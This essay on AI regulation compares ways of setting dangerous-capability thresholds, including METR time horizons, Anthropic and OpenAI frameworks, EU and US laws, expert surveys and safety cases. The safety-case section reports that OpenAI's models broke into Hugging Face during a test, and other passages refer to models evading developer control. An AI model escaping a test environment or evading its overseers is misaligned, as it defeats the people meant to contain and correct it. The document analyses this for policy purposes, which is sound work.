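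The new spacing is uncertain. The researchers tested whether language models could estimate a full group's results from a subgroup's. The average error was 3 or 4 percentage points on one set of cognitive tests, but 12 to 16 points on international mathematics and science tests. Easy questions also greatly outnumbered hard ones, so the calibration is probably weakest at the difficulty levels where dangerous tasks would fall.

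### Why METR's time horizon isn't absolute

The time horizon shows how a measurement can look independent of people without being so. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced it to express AI abilities in terms of human ones. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has a model attempt the same tasks. It fits the same kind of S-shaped curve as ADeLe, with human time in place of demand:

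success probability = 1 / (1 + (human time / horizon)^k)

The horizon is the task length, measured by how long a human takes, at which the model succeeds half the time, and k again sets the steepness. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours by November 2026. In an article on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) explains that the horizon is the amount of human labor a model can replace with a 50% success rate, not how long the model works, and that models are usually much faster than people on the tasks they solve.

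A threshold of, say, 40 hours still depends on human skill, because the amount of work done in an hour depends on who does it. If METR had timed people who worked twice as fast, every human time in the formula would halve, and a model's horizon would fall from 27 hours to 13.5 without any change in its abilities. METR's testers were skilled professionals, and it acknowledges that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster.

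The result also depends on how METR combines different people's times. It uses the geometric mean, which gives less weight to very slow attempts than an ordinary average does. An ordinary average would be about 25% longer. If the same held for the newer tasks, 27 hours would become roughly 34.

The human time for a task is often an estimate, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that this is more common for long tasks than for short ones. This is probably because timing people on long tasks takes so much skilled work. Timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours, assuming everyone finished. As models improve, measuring them depends more on tasks that hardly anyone has timed.

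The statistical uncertainty can also be too wide to show whether a model has crossed a threshold. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Cotra gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. A threshold of 10 hours would fall inside both intervals, so METR could not have said with confidence whether either model had crossed it. METR has since added harder tasks, partly because it was running out of tasks that were hard enough.

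Equal increases in human time don't correspond to equal increases in difficulty for a model either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analyzed results from 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly changed between tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30. Difficulty therefore rose much less from 3 minutes to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases in human time.

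The kind of task matters even more. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer by sight than for software tasks. It estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. The November results for public models also included work that calls for judgment, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that METR staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. A 27-hour horizon on tasks with checkable answers is therefore weak evidence about a weapons project, where much of the work is physical or hard to check.

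Relying on human completion times is much less of a problem when the horizon is used to measure the speed of progress. If METR's testers all took twice as long as they should, every model's horizon would double, but the doubling time would stay the same. METR originally found a doubling every six to seven months, while Kinniment and colleagues report one about every 3.6 months. The comparison isn't exact, because the tasks have changed. Errors that grow with task length also wouldn't cancel out, and METR acknowledges that they could distort its estimates of acceleration.

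A regulator could set a fixed threshold at solving half of a named set of tasks. The hours a skilled person needs for the tasks would then only help explain the result, so nobody would have to agree on them. But someone would have to keep the tasks out of training data and replace any that leaked, and changing the tasks can change what is being measured. In January, METR (2026) described its move to a new set of tasks as a "slight change in the quantity being estimated".

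### Anthropic's specialists and research staff

Anthropic combines a complete outcome with a human standard in two of its thresholds. One concerns new chemical or biological weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model crosses this threshold if a well-resourced team could use it to complete the whole project, from design to deployment, without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise need.

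Footnotes make this threshold more precise than the one for known weapons. The team might have millions of dollars and support from people with recent PhDs from top programs. The number of specialists might be in the hundreds. "Otherwise" might mean a world where the best AI models available are those from 2023.

If Anthropic removed the mention of specialists, most of the threshold would remain. An evaluator could still ask whether this team could complete the project with the model but not with the AI models of 2023. The team is an input to that question because it describes the attacker, while the mention of specialists mainly explains why the project used to be out of reach. A model could therefore cross the threshold by finding a route that no specialist would have taken.

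However, Anthropic also describes the model as one that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that now limits such projects. An evaluator who can't safely run the project may test this by comparing the model's answers with those of specialists. The specialists' performance then becomes the measure, even though good written answers are weak evidence of success in the laboratory, and a model might help the team succeed without matching the specialists. Comparing the model with humans does harm only if evaluators treat the result as a substitute for the outcome, which is whether the team would succeed with the model's help.

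The second wording, part of the automated-research threshold, concerns models replacing Anthropic's whole research staff at competitive costs, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. This wording uses the staff's work to measure how much research the models must do, so without the reference to staff, that amount would be unspecified.

Comparing a model with the research staff makes some sense because the danger is that research could continue quickly without people. But the staff's work changes as models improve. If models take over most of the coding, researchers will spend more time choosing what to study and checking results. A model that could have replaced the staff of 2024 might then be unable to replace the staff of 2026, even if it could speed up research enormously.

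The cost condition can move the threshold too. Suppose the staff cost $1 billion a year and a model that could replace them would cost $6 billion to run. The model would not meet the condition, because the limit is $5 billion. If salaries rose by half, the limit would rise to $7.5 billion and the same model would meet it. Anthropic could avoid both problems by fixing the comparison to the staff, work and costs of a particular year.

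A doubling in the pace of progress, the other way to cross Anthropic's threshold, also needs a human standard, because its baseline is roughly what human researchers achieved without AI. This is a minor problem when the baseline is a past period, because the record no longer changes. Estimating what people would achieve today without AI is harder, and will get harder still as fewer researchers work without it.

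### The case for keeping a human reference

Romero and colleagues argue that human comparisons have been poor because researchers used small, convenient samples and treated "human level" as a single point. They would keep people as the reference and measure them better. They point out that units often start from something familiar, such as a foot or the power of a horse. Once people agree on the length of a foot, they can use it to measure things unrelated to feet.

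The analogy supports using people to set up a scale. But anyone can measure a table in feet without finding another person's foot, while measuring a new 50-hour task in human time requires finding skilled people and timing them, or guessing how long they would take. The ADeLe rubrics are closer to a ruler in this respect because a rater can apply them without testing anyone.

Comparison with humans can also connect old tests to new ones. A score of 60% on a new benchmark may reflect more ability than 90% on the one it replaced. If evaluators know how hard the questions on both tests are for people, they can put the results on one scale. They could use a group of AI models as the reference instead, but that group changes much faster than the human population.

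A human scale only works if questions that are harder for people are also harder for models. Romero and colleagues cite evidence that the two are correlated, and METR's results broadly agree. Exceptions include the tasks between 2 and 30 minutes in Fithian's analysis. METR also notes that in an OpenAI test based on paid software jobs, the price of a job didn't predict whether a model could do it, although price should roughly reflect how long an engineer would need. A human scale is therefore more useful for broad comparisons than for deciding whether a model can do a particular dangerous task.

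Policymakers also need to understand what a threshold means. A minister told that a model completed 32 steps in a simulated network will probably ask whether that is a lot, and "about 20 hours of a person's work" is a helpful answer. Evaluators can give that answer without defining the threshold in hours of human work.

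## Which thresholds a regulator can use

A company that breaks a law based on a threshold can argue in court that its model never crossed it. A threshold in law therefore has to meet some practical requirements as well as track danger:

- Developers and regulators should know early, preferably before training, whether a model will cross it.
- Someone other than the developer should be able to check the result.
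- The result should be hard to dispute, so that two competent people with the same evidence would agree on it.
- Checking should be cheap enough to repeat for every model that might cross the threshold.
- The government should be able to update the threshold quickly.

California's SB 53 lists similar criteria. By January 2027, and every year after that, a state department has to recommend whether to update the law's definitions. It must aim for simple definitions that developers can apply before training and outsiders can verify. Training compute does well on all three criteria, which helps explain why lawmakers keep choosing it.

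### The law in December 2026

The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". They must test the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act applies these duties to models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has such capabilities.

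A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or reasonably foreseeing that it will (AlgeriaTech, *Why 2 August 2026 Is the Real Enforcement Date*). Developers plan large training runs in advance, so the notice can arrive before training starts.

A developer can rebut the presumption by sending arguments with its notification. It has to show that the model's specific characteristics make it an exception that poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can reject arguments that lack enough support. Once a model has been designated, the developer must wait at least six months before asking the Commission to reconsider.

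The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. An annex to the Act lists the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the training data, benchmark results, the model's autonomy and tools, and the number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. EU law can therefore account for how widely people use a model, which a pure capability threshold leaves out.

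The Commission can change the compute figure without a new law, although the European Parliament and the member states can object. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update but that the Commission had not committed to one. The figure dates from 2023, and tens of models were likely to pass it within months. The EU has since amended other parts of the Act. According to the law firm Steptoe, the changes delay the obligations for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but those obligations depend on a system's purpose, not its training compute.

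A voluntary code of practice gives developers one way to show that they comply with the Act. It singles out four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. For each risk, a developer that signs the code must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. The developer chooses how to word the tiers and can add estimates of risk.

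OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to explain how it meets the code and California's law. The middle tier for biological and chemical weapons uses the same words about "novice actors" as the company's Preparedness Framework. The middle tier for loss of control describes a model whose impact is "broadly equivalent to an expert human" doing complex work. OpenAI gives no levels for harmful manipulation, and thinks monitoring after release may work better for that risk than testing beforehand. A compute threshold in law thus decides which developers have to write capability tiers, but they can still define those tiers by human skill. It is doubtful whether anyone can usefully measure a tier that depends on "meaningful" help for a novice.

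SB 53, in effect since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, as TensorFeed notes. Those developers must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they set thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage.

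The incident must also involve a model giving "expert-level assistance" with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. California's law therefore also refers to human skill, and a court may have to decide what counts as expert-level help.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same compute figure and, since its March 2026 amendment, the same figures for harm. Neither state specifies what probability of such an incident is too high. Suppose a developer estimates that its model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of contributing to an incident that kills more than 50 people. The law doesn't make clear whether that risk is "material", so two developers with the same estimate could treat it differently.

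| Law | Whom it covers | What it aims to prevent | Who defines dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of models above 10^25 FLOP, by presumption, and of others that the Commission designates | Systemic risks, with no set number of deaths or dollars | Developers, with a voluntary code that calls for measurable tiers |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | One incident with more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | Developers, in frameworks they publish |
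| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | The same | Developers |
| US executive order of 2023, revoked in 2025 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | Serious risks to security, the economy or public health, with no set figure | Left open, but developers had to report test results |

All three current laws use compute to set whom they cover, and they describe what developers must guard against in terms of harm. Developers have to work out for themselves which capabilities could lead to that harm.

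According to Pistillo and colleagues, the executive order was the first law or order to put a compute threshold into effect. The order was concerned with models that could, for instance, make it substantially easier for non-experts to develop weapons. Its threshold of 10^26 operations was a temporary substitute for such capabilities, which are harder to measure, and was to apply until the Commerce Department came up with a better definition. President Trump revoked the order on returning to office in January 2025.

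California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. The cost condition would have raised the compute threshold as computing got cheaper. At Heim and Koessler's estimate of $70 million for 10^26 operations, $100 million would have paid for about 1.4 × 10^26 operations in 2024 and, if prices halve every two years, about 2.9 × 10^26 in 2026. This would have helped keep small developers out of the law's scope, but the law would also have missed increasingly capable models, both because the compute threshold rose and because better training methods get more capability from each operation.

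### What experts wanted

The OECD and GovAI survey took place in September and October 2024, before SB 53 or the RAISE Act became law. Schuett and colleagues invited 379 experts, and 166 took part. The participants, who came from universities, governments, companies and civil society, rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

Survey respondents agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (average 1.56). They agreed almost as strongly that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54). They also agreed that a company should examine a system further before release if it exceeds a risk threshold (1.49), that thresholds should be "future-proof", in the survey's sense of frequently updated (1.47), and that authorities should be able to enforce them (1.46).

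The experts most disliked the idea of AI companies alone setting the thresholds (−1.43). They didn't want governments to do it alone either (−0.42), and preferred panels that also include academics, civil society and the people affected (1.08). The laws passed since then give governments control of the compute figure and the definition of harm, but they come quite close to letting AI companies alone set the capability thresholds.

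Participants were more divided on training compute than on any other subject. Their average score for the statement that some thresholds should use compute was only 0.28. They widely agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable (1.20), but they supported using it to select systems for closer examination (0.68). A public consultation with 45 participants had a similar result. Of those who discussed compute, 26 thought it should complement other thresholds, three thought it was enough by itself, and four strongly opposed using it.

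Some of this disagreement was between people in the private sector and everyone else:

| Statement | Private sector | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Compute thresholds should identify systems that need further scrutiny | −0.17 | 0.79 |
| Models with downloadable weights should have separate thresholds | −0.42 | 0.52 |
| Companies should notify an independent public body if a model exceeds a capability threshold | 0.50 | 1.33 |
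| The limits of current tests make capability thresholds hard to set and evaluate | 0.67 | 1.45 |
| Capability thresholds should be based on risk thresholds | −0.08 | 0.70 |

Private-sector participants may know more about the weaknesses of compute as a measure. But they were also less worried than others about the weaknesses of capability tests, so technical knowledge probably isn't the whole explanation. All five private-sector averages, except perhaps the one about tests, would lead to fewer or looser duties for companies than the other group's averages would.

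The gap deserves some caution because the private-sector group may have been very small. Each of its averages is a whole number of twelfths, as you would expect with 12 respondents. "Private sector" also includes people who don't work for AI developers. The survey ran just as OpenAI was releasing its first reasoning model, so most participants had not seen the later evidence that modest extra training can greatly improve a model. They might be more skeptical of compute today.

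### The five measures as legal triggers

The table applies the five practical requirements to each measure. It leaves out how well the measure tracks danger.

| Measure | Known early | Checkable by outsiders | Hard to dispute | Affordable | Easy to update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, from the training plan | Yes, from company and hardware records | Mostly, if the rules say what to count | Yes | Yes, but a new figure is hard to justify |
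| End-to-end tasks | No, it takes a working model | Yes, with access to the model | Success is, failure isn't | For developers, but less so for small evaluators | Only by building new tests |
| Expected harm | Only roughly | The arithmetic is, but most of the inputs aren't | No | Not if experts must estimate every model | The limit can stay, but the estimates need constant revision |
| Cognitive demands | No, it takes a working model | Yes, with access to the model | Not yet, since ratings can be off by a level | Yes | Questions are easy to replace, but harder levels don't exist yet |
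| Speed of AI progress | Only as a forecast | Partly, since the newest models are internal | No | No, METR spent eleven weeks at one company | Benchmarks need regular replacement |

An imprecise measure can still be hard to dispute for most models. Even with the 30% error that the Commission tolerates in compute estimates, a developer could honestly place a model on the wrong side of the 10^25 FLOP threshold only if its true training compute was between about 0.77 × 10^25 and 1.43 × 10^25 FLOP. A developer could not plausibly dispute that a model trained with 10^26 FLOP is over the threshold. But a word such as "meaningful" has no agreed margin of error, so developers could dispute almost any result.

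In tests of complete tasks, a success is stronger evidence about a model's capability than a failure. If an independent evaluator records a model taking over a simulated network, the developer can argue that the network was too easy but can't deny that the model did it. A failure, however, could be due to a small token budget or weak tools. In its governance framework, OpenAI likewise treats a single round of capability testing as a lower bound on what the model may turn out to do. A law could therefore add duties when a model succeeds without exempting every model that fails.

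Evaluators can get earlier results by testing unfinished versions of a model. The surveyed experts gave moderate support to evaluations during training (0.83), less than to evaluations before release (1.46) or at regular intervals (1.41). A test halfway through training would give a regulator some warning, but the model may already need the first safeguards, such as protection against theft, by then.

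Expected harm is the hardest measure to use as a strict trigger. A court would have to choose between experts whose estimates can differ tenfold, and a developer could always commission another estimate. The surveyed experts gave an average response of 0.00 when asked whether exceeding a risk threshold should automatically block a release, given how unreliable the estimates are.

Legislatures are poorly suited to updating thresholds, whether that means changing a number or replacing a whole test. Amodei (2026) points out in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Congress can take several years to act, and that AI can advance beyond recognition in that time. The EU handles this better than California because the Commission can change the figure itself, while in California the state department only recommends changes and the legislature has to pass them. But Bertuzzi's report suggests that the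 power to update a figure quickly doesn't ensure that anyone will use it.

### Combining the measures in layers

Governments don't have to choose one measure for every purpose. Pistillo and colleagues treat compute as a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny, with other methods taking over once the filter has selected a model. A law that followed this approach fully would have three layers:

1. Training compute selects models before or during training. Their developers have to notify the regulator, secure the models and prepare for testing.
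2. Capability tests, such as simulated network attacks, show what the selected models can do. The results determine which safeguards a developer needs.
3. Risk estimates determine where the lines in the second layer should be. If a model that takes over a corporate network would push expected harm above an acceptable level under public access, that result becomes the threshold for extra safeguards.

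The regulator needs risk estimates before any model takes the tests, although they come last in this list. It can spend months on them because it doesn't have to repeat them for every model. An expert panel might revise the thresholds once a year, and the regulator would use them for every test until the next revision. In court, the dispute would be about whether the model passed a specified test, and nobody would have to defend a new estimate in dollars.

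The survey results broadly support this division. Participants favored using capability thresholds to decide when a model needs more safeguards (1.21) and risk thresholds to inform release decisions (1.22). They gave weaker support to the two steps that connect the layers, which are using compute to select models for scrutiny (0.68) and using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds (0.56). The private-sector group slightly disagreed with both of these steps, so companies might resist them.

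Translating a risk limit into a test result is also technically difficult. Several participants raised this problem at a workshop that AISI and the OECD held during the AI Action Summit, according to the OECD's account. Some thought AI was too new and too general-purpose for risk limits like those used in aviation and nuclear power. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when discussion of its limits began. That is a fair point about newness, but AI has many more uses than a nuclear plant, so a regulator would need a separate risk model for each way of misusing an AI model.

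A layered system can miss a dangerous model at more than one point. Suppose 95% of dangerous models are above the compute figure, and tests recognize 80% of the dangerous models that evaluators examine. Together, the layers catch:

0.95 × 0.80 = 76% of dangerous models

Halving the number of dangerous models that the compute filter misses would raise this to 78%, while halving the number that the tests miss would raise it to about 86%. These percentages are invented, but the tests may well be the weaker layer in practice, in which case a regulator would gain more from improving them than from adjusting the compute figure. The reverse would be true if efficient training methods let many dangerous models stay below that figure.

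One layer can also make up for gaps in another. In the EU, the Commission can bring a model under the rules if it falls below the compute figure but turns out to have a dangerous ability. California and New York have no equivalent power, so a highly capable model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations would stay outside their laws until the legislatures changed the definition. The EU's compute figure is a tenth of theirs and would cover that model.

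Current laws contain the first layer and part of the third. They define severe harm, at least in the two US states, but set no acceptable probability and have no public process for translating the definition into test results. Each developer sets the second layer in its own framework. To complete the design, a government would have to name the tests, say who runs them, and attach duties to particular results.

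### Coverage relative to the best models

A law could drop the fixed compute figure and instead cover any model that performs nearly as well as the best ones. It would then cover a model like o1, which was much more capable than expected from its training compute, and it would not need a new figure each time methods improved.

Existing law already contains this idea. The EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold is only a presumption, and the underlying definition refers to the most advanced models. California's annual review is meant to keep its law focused on models at the frontier of AI development. OpenAI's policy chief, Lehane (2026), makes a similar proposal in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. He calls for mandatory national rules based on capabilities, which would apply to the "handful of well-resourced laboratories" with the most capable systems and exempt startups and researchers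 far from the frontier. The proposal gives no figure for how close to the frontier a developer must be to be covered.

If the law covered every model within 10 points of the best score on a combined index of abilities, a new release could take an older model out of its scope. On the index that Anthropic used, Claude Opus 4.6 had the company's highest score in early 2026, at 152. If no other developer had a better model, the law would cover models scoring 142 or higher. Mythos Preview scored 161 in April, which would raise the cutoff to 151. A rival's model with a score of 148 would be covered in March but not in April, although it hadn't changed and might still be dangerous.

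A regulator could prevent this by capping the cutoff. If a model scoring 145 showed a dangerous ability, for example, the cutoff could never rise above 145 after that. The law would then cover more models each year as smaller developers caught up, the same burden that comes with lowering a compute threshold. Without a cap, the rule would stop covering new models with dangerous abilities already seen in earlier ones, as a moving compute threshold does.

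Timing is a bigger weakness. A developer can't know its model's score before training it, and it can't know the cutoff without knowing how well its competitors' latest models do, some of which are secret. If the regulator counts only released models, a company could keep a far more capable model for internal use without it being counted. The EU's combination seems sensible because the compute presumption gives an early answer that the Commission can later correct with evidence about the model's abilities.

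A relative rule also needs a measure that every developer will accept. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has urged rival companies to use perplexity and to agree on shared safety limits, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = e^(average loss per token)

A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. A lower perplexity means better prediction. The measure takes little compute, needs no human graders and doesn't reach a ceiling as quickly as an exam does. An evaluator would still have to keep the test text out of the training data and correct for differences in how models divide text into tokens.

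Perplexity is closely related to what scaling laws predict, so it would probably have some of the same weaknesses as compute. Reasoning training doesn't aim to improve a model's prediction of ordinary text, so a regulator relying on perplexity alone could miss much of the difference between GPT-4o and o1. Perplexity would be more useful for comparing models before reasoning training.

A threshold could also compare AI systems with people instead of with the best existing models. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". Legislators who adopted such limits would have to decide which people to compare systems with and on which abilities, much as companies do now when their thresholds refer to novices and experts.

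### Written safety arguments

Some developers are moving at least partly away from fixed triggers. Instead, a developer would write a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Regulators already require safety cases for some aircraft, medical devices and defense software.

A safety case starts with a claim, for example that releasing a model to the public won't make a biological attack significantly more likely. The developer divides this into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. It might argue that the model can't help with the hardest stages of an attack, that its filters block most requests about the other stages, and that monitoring would catch a persistent user. If one of these claims turned out to be wrong, a reader could see how much of the argument was still valid.

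Anthropic moved in this direction in 2026. Its earlier policy used AI Safety Levels to tie each capability threshold to a standard set of safeguards. The current version keeps the thresholds, but recommends that developers past a threshold make "a strong argument" that the relevant harm won't become significantly more likely. Anthropic says it made the change because it can't specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold or which safeguards will be enough. The thresholds still determine when a developer needs to make an argument.

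OpenAI has linked safety arguments to stages of a model's development. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any large reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities keep appearing. By November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required one review before a model moved from research to use by staff and another before release.

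An advantage of this approach is that it puts the burden of proof on the developer. Under a threshold based on completing a simulated attack, a model that fails all ten of its attempts is below the threshold. In a safety case, the developer would have to explain why ten failures are enough evidence when the true success rate could still be as high as 31%. The developer might run more attempts, or point out that the model never got past the first few steps.

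Safety arguments can also cover dangers that nobody wrote into a threshold. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, no attacker was misusing them, so a misuse threshold would not have applied. A safety case for the test would have had to show that the models couldn't get out, and a reviewer might have questioned how well the environment was sealed. Safety arguments can also account for safeguards. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people can misuse a system depends on the safeguards its developer puts in place and how it tests them. A threshold on training compute or capability doesn't account for either.

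The main objection to safety arguments is that they are harder to enforce. A court can establish that a company trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and published no framework. It would have far more trouble deciding whether a 200-page argument about biological risk was strong enough, especially if each side had its own experts. The developer also knows much more about the model than anyone reviewing the argument, and can choose which evidence to emphasize.

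Anthropic's procedure shows how much still depends on the developer. The company publishes a risk report every three to six months, and under some conditions an outside reviewer with no financial interest in the company receives a nearly unredacted version and publishes comments. This review is mandatory if the report covers a model past the threshold for automated research and leaves out information that outsiders would need to judge the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, can also request a public or private review. The reviewer can criticize the report but can't block the final decision, which the chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer make. The board and the trust must also approve the decision if the company's argument depends heavily on competitors' models being just as risky.

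Anthropic writes that the best solution is probably for third parties to decide which developers must make safety arguments and whether those arguments are adequate. The surveyed experts similarly preferred accredited third parties (1.28) to state bodies (0.89) or AI companies (0.79) for checking whether a system exceeds a threshold. Independent assessors may be hard to find, since most specialists work for the developers or depend on them for access. California's legislature has passed SB 813, a bill to designate independent organizations qualified to assess AI risks, and Lehane announced OpenAI's support for it in September.

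A law could make safety arguments easier to enforce by combining them with fixed rules. It could require any developer that crosses a compute threshold to submit an argument by a set date, attach specified test results, and give an accredited reviewer access to the model. A court could decide fairly easily whether the developer had done these things. The law could also require extra safeguards after a few specified results, such as an independently recorded takeover of a defended network, however persuasive the argument is. The reviewer would still have to judge the cases these rules don't settle. A developer could challenge that judgment, so the regulator would need enough specialists of its own to defend it.
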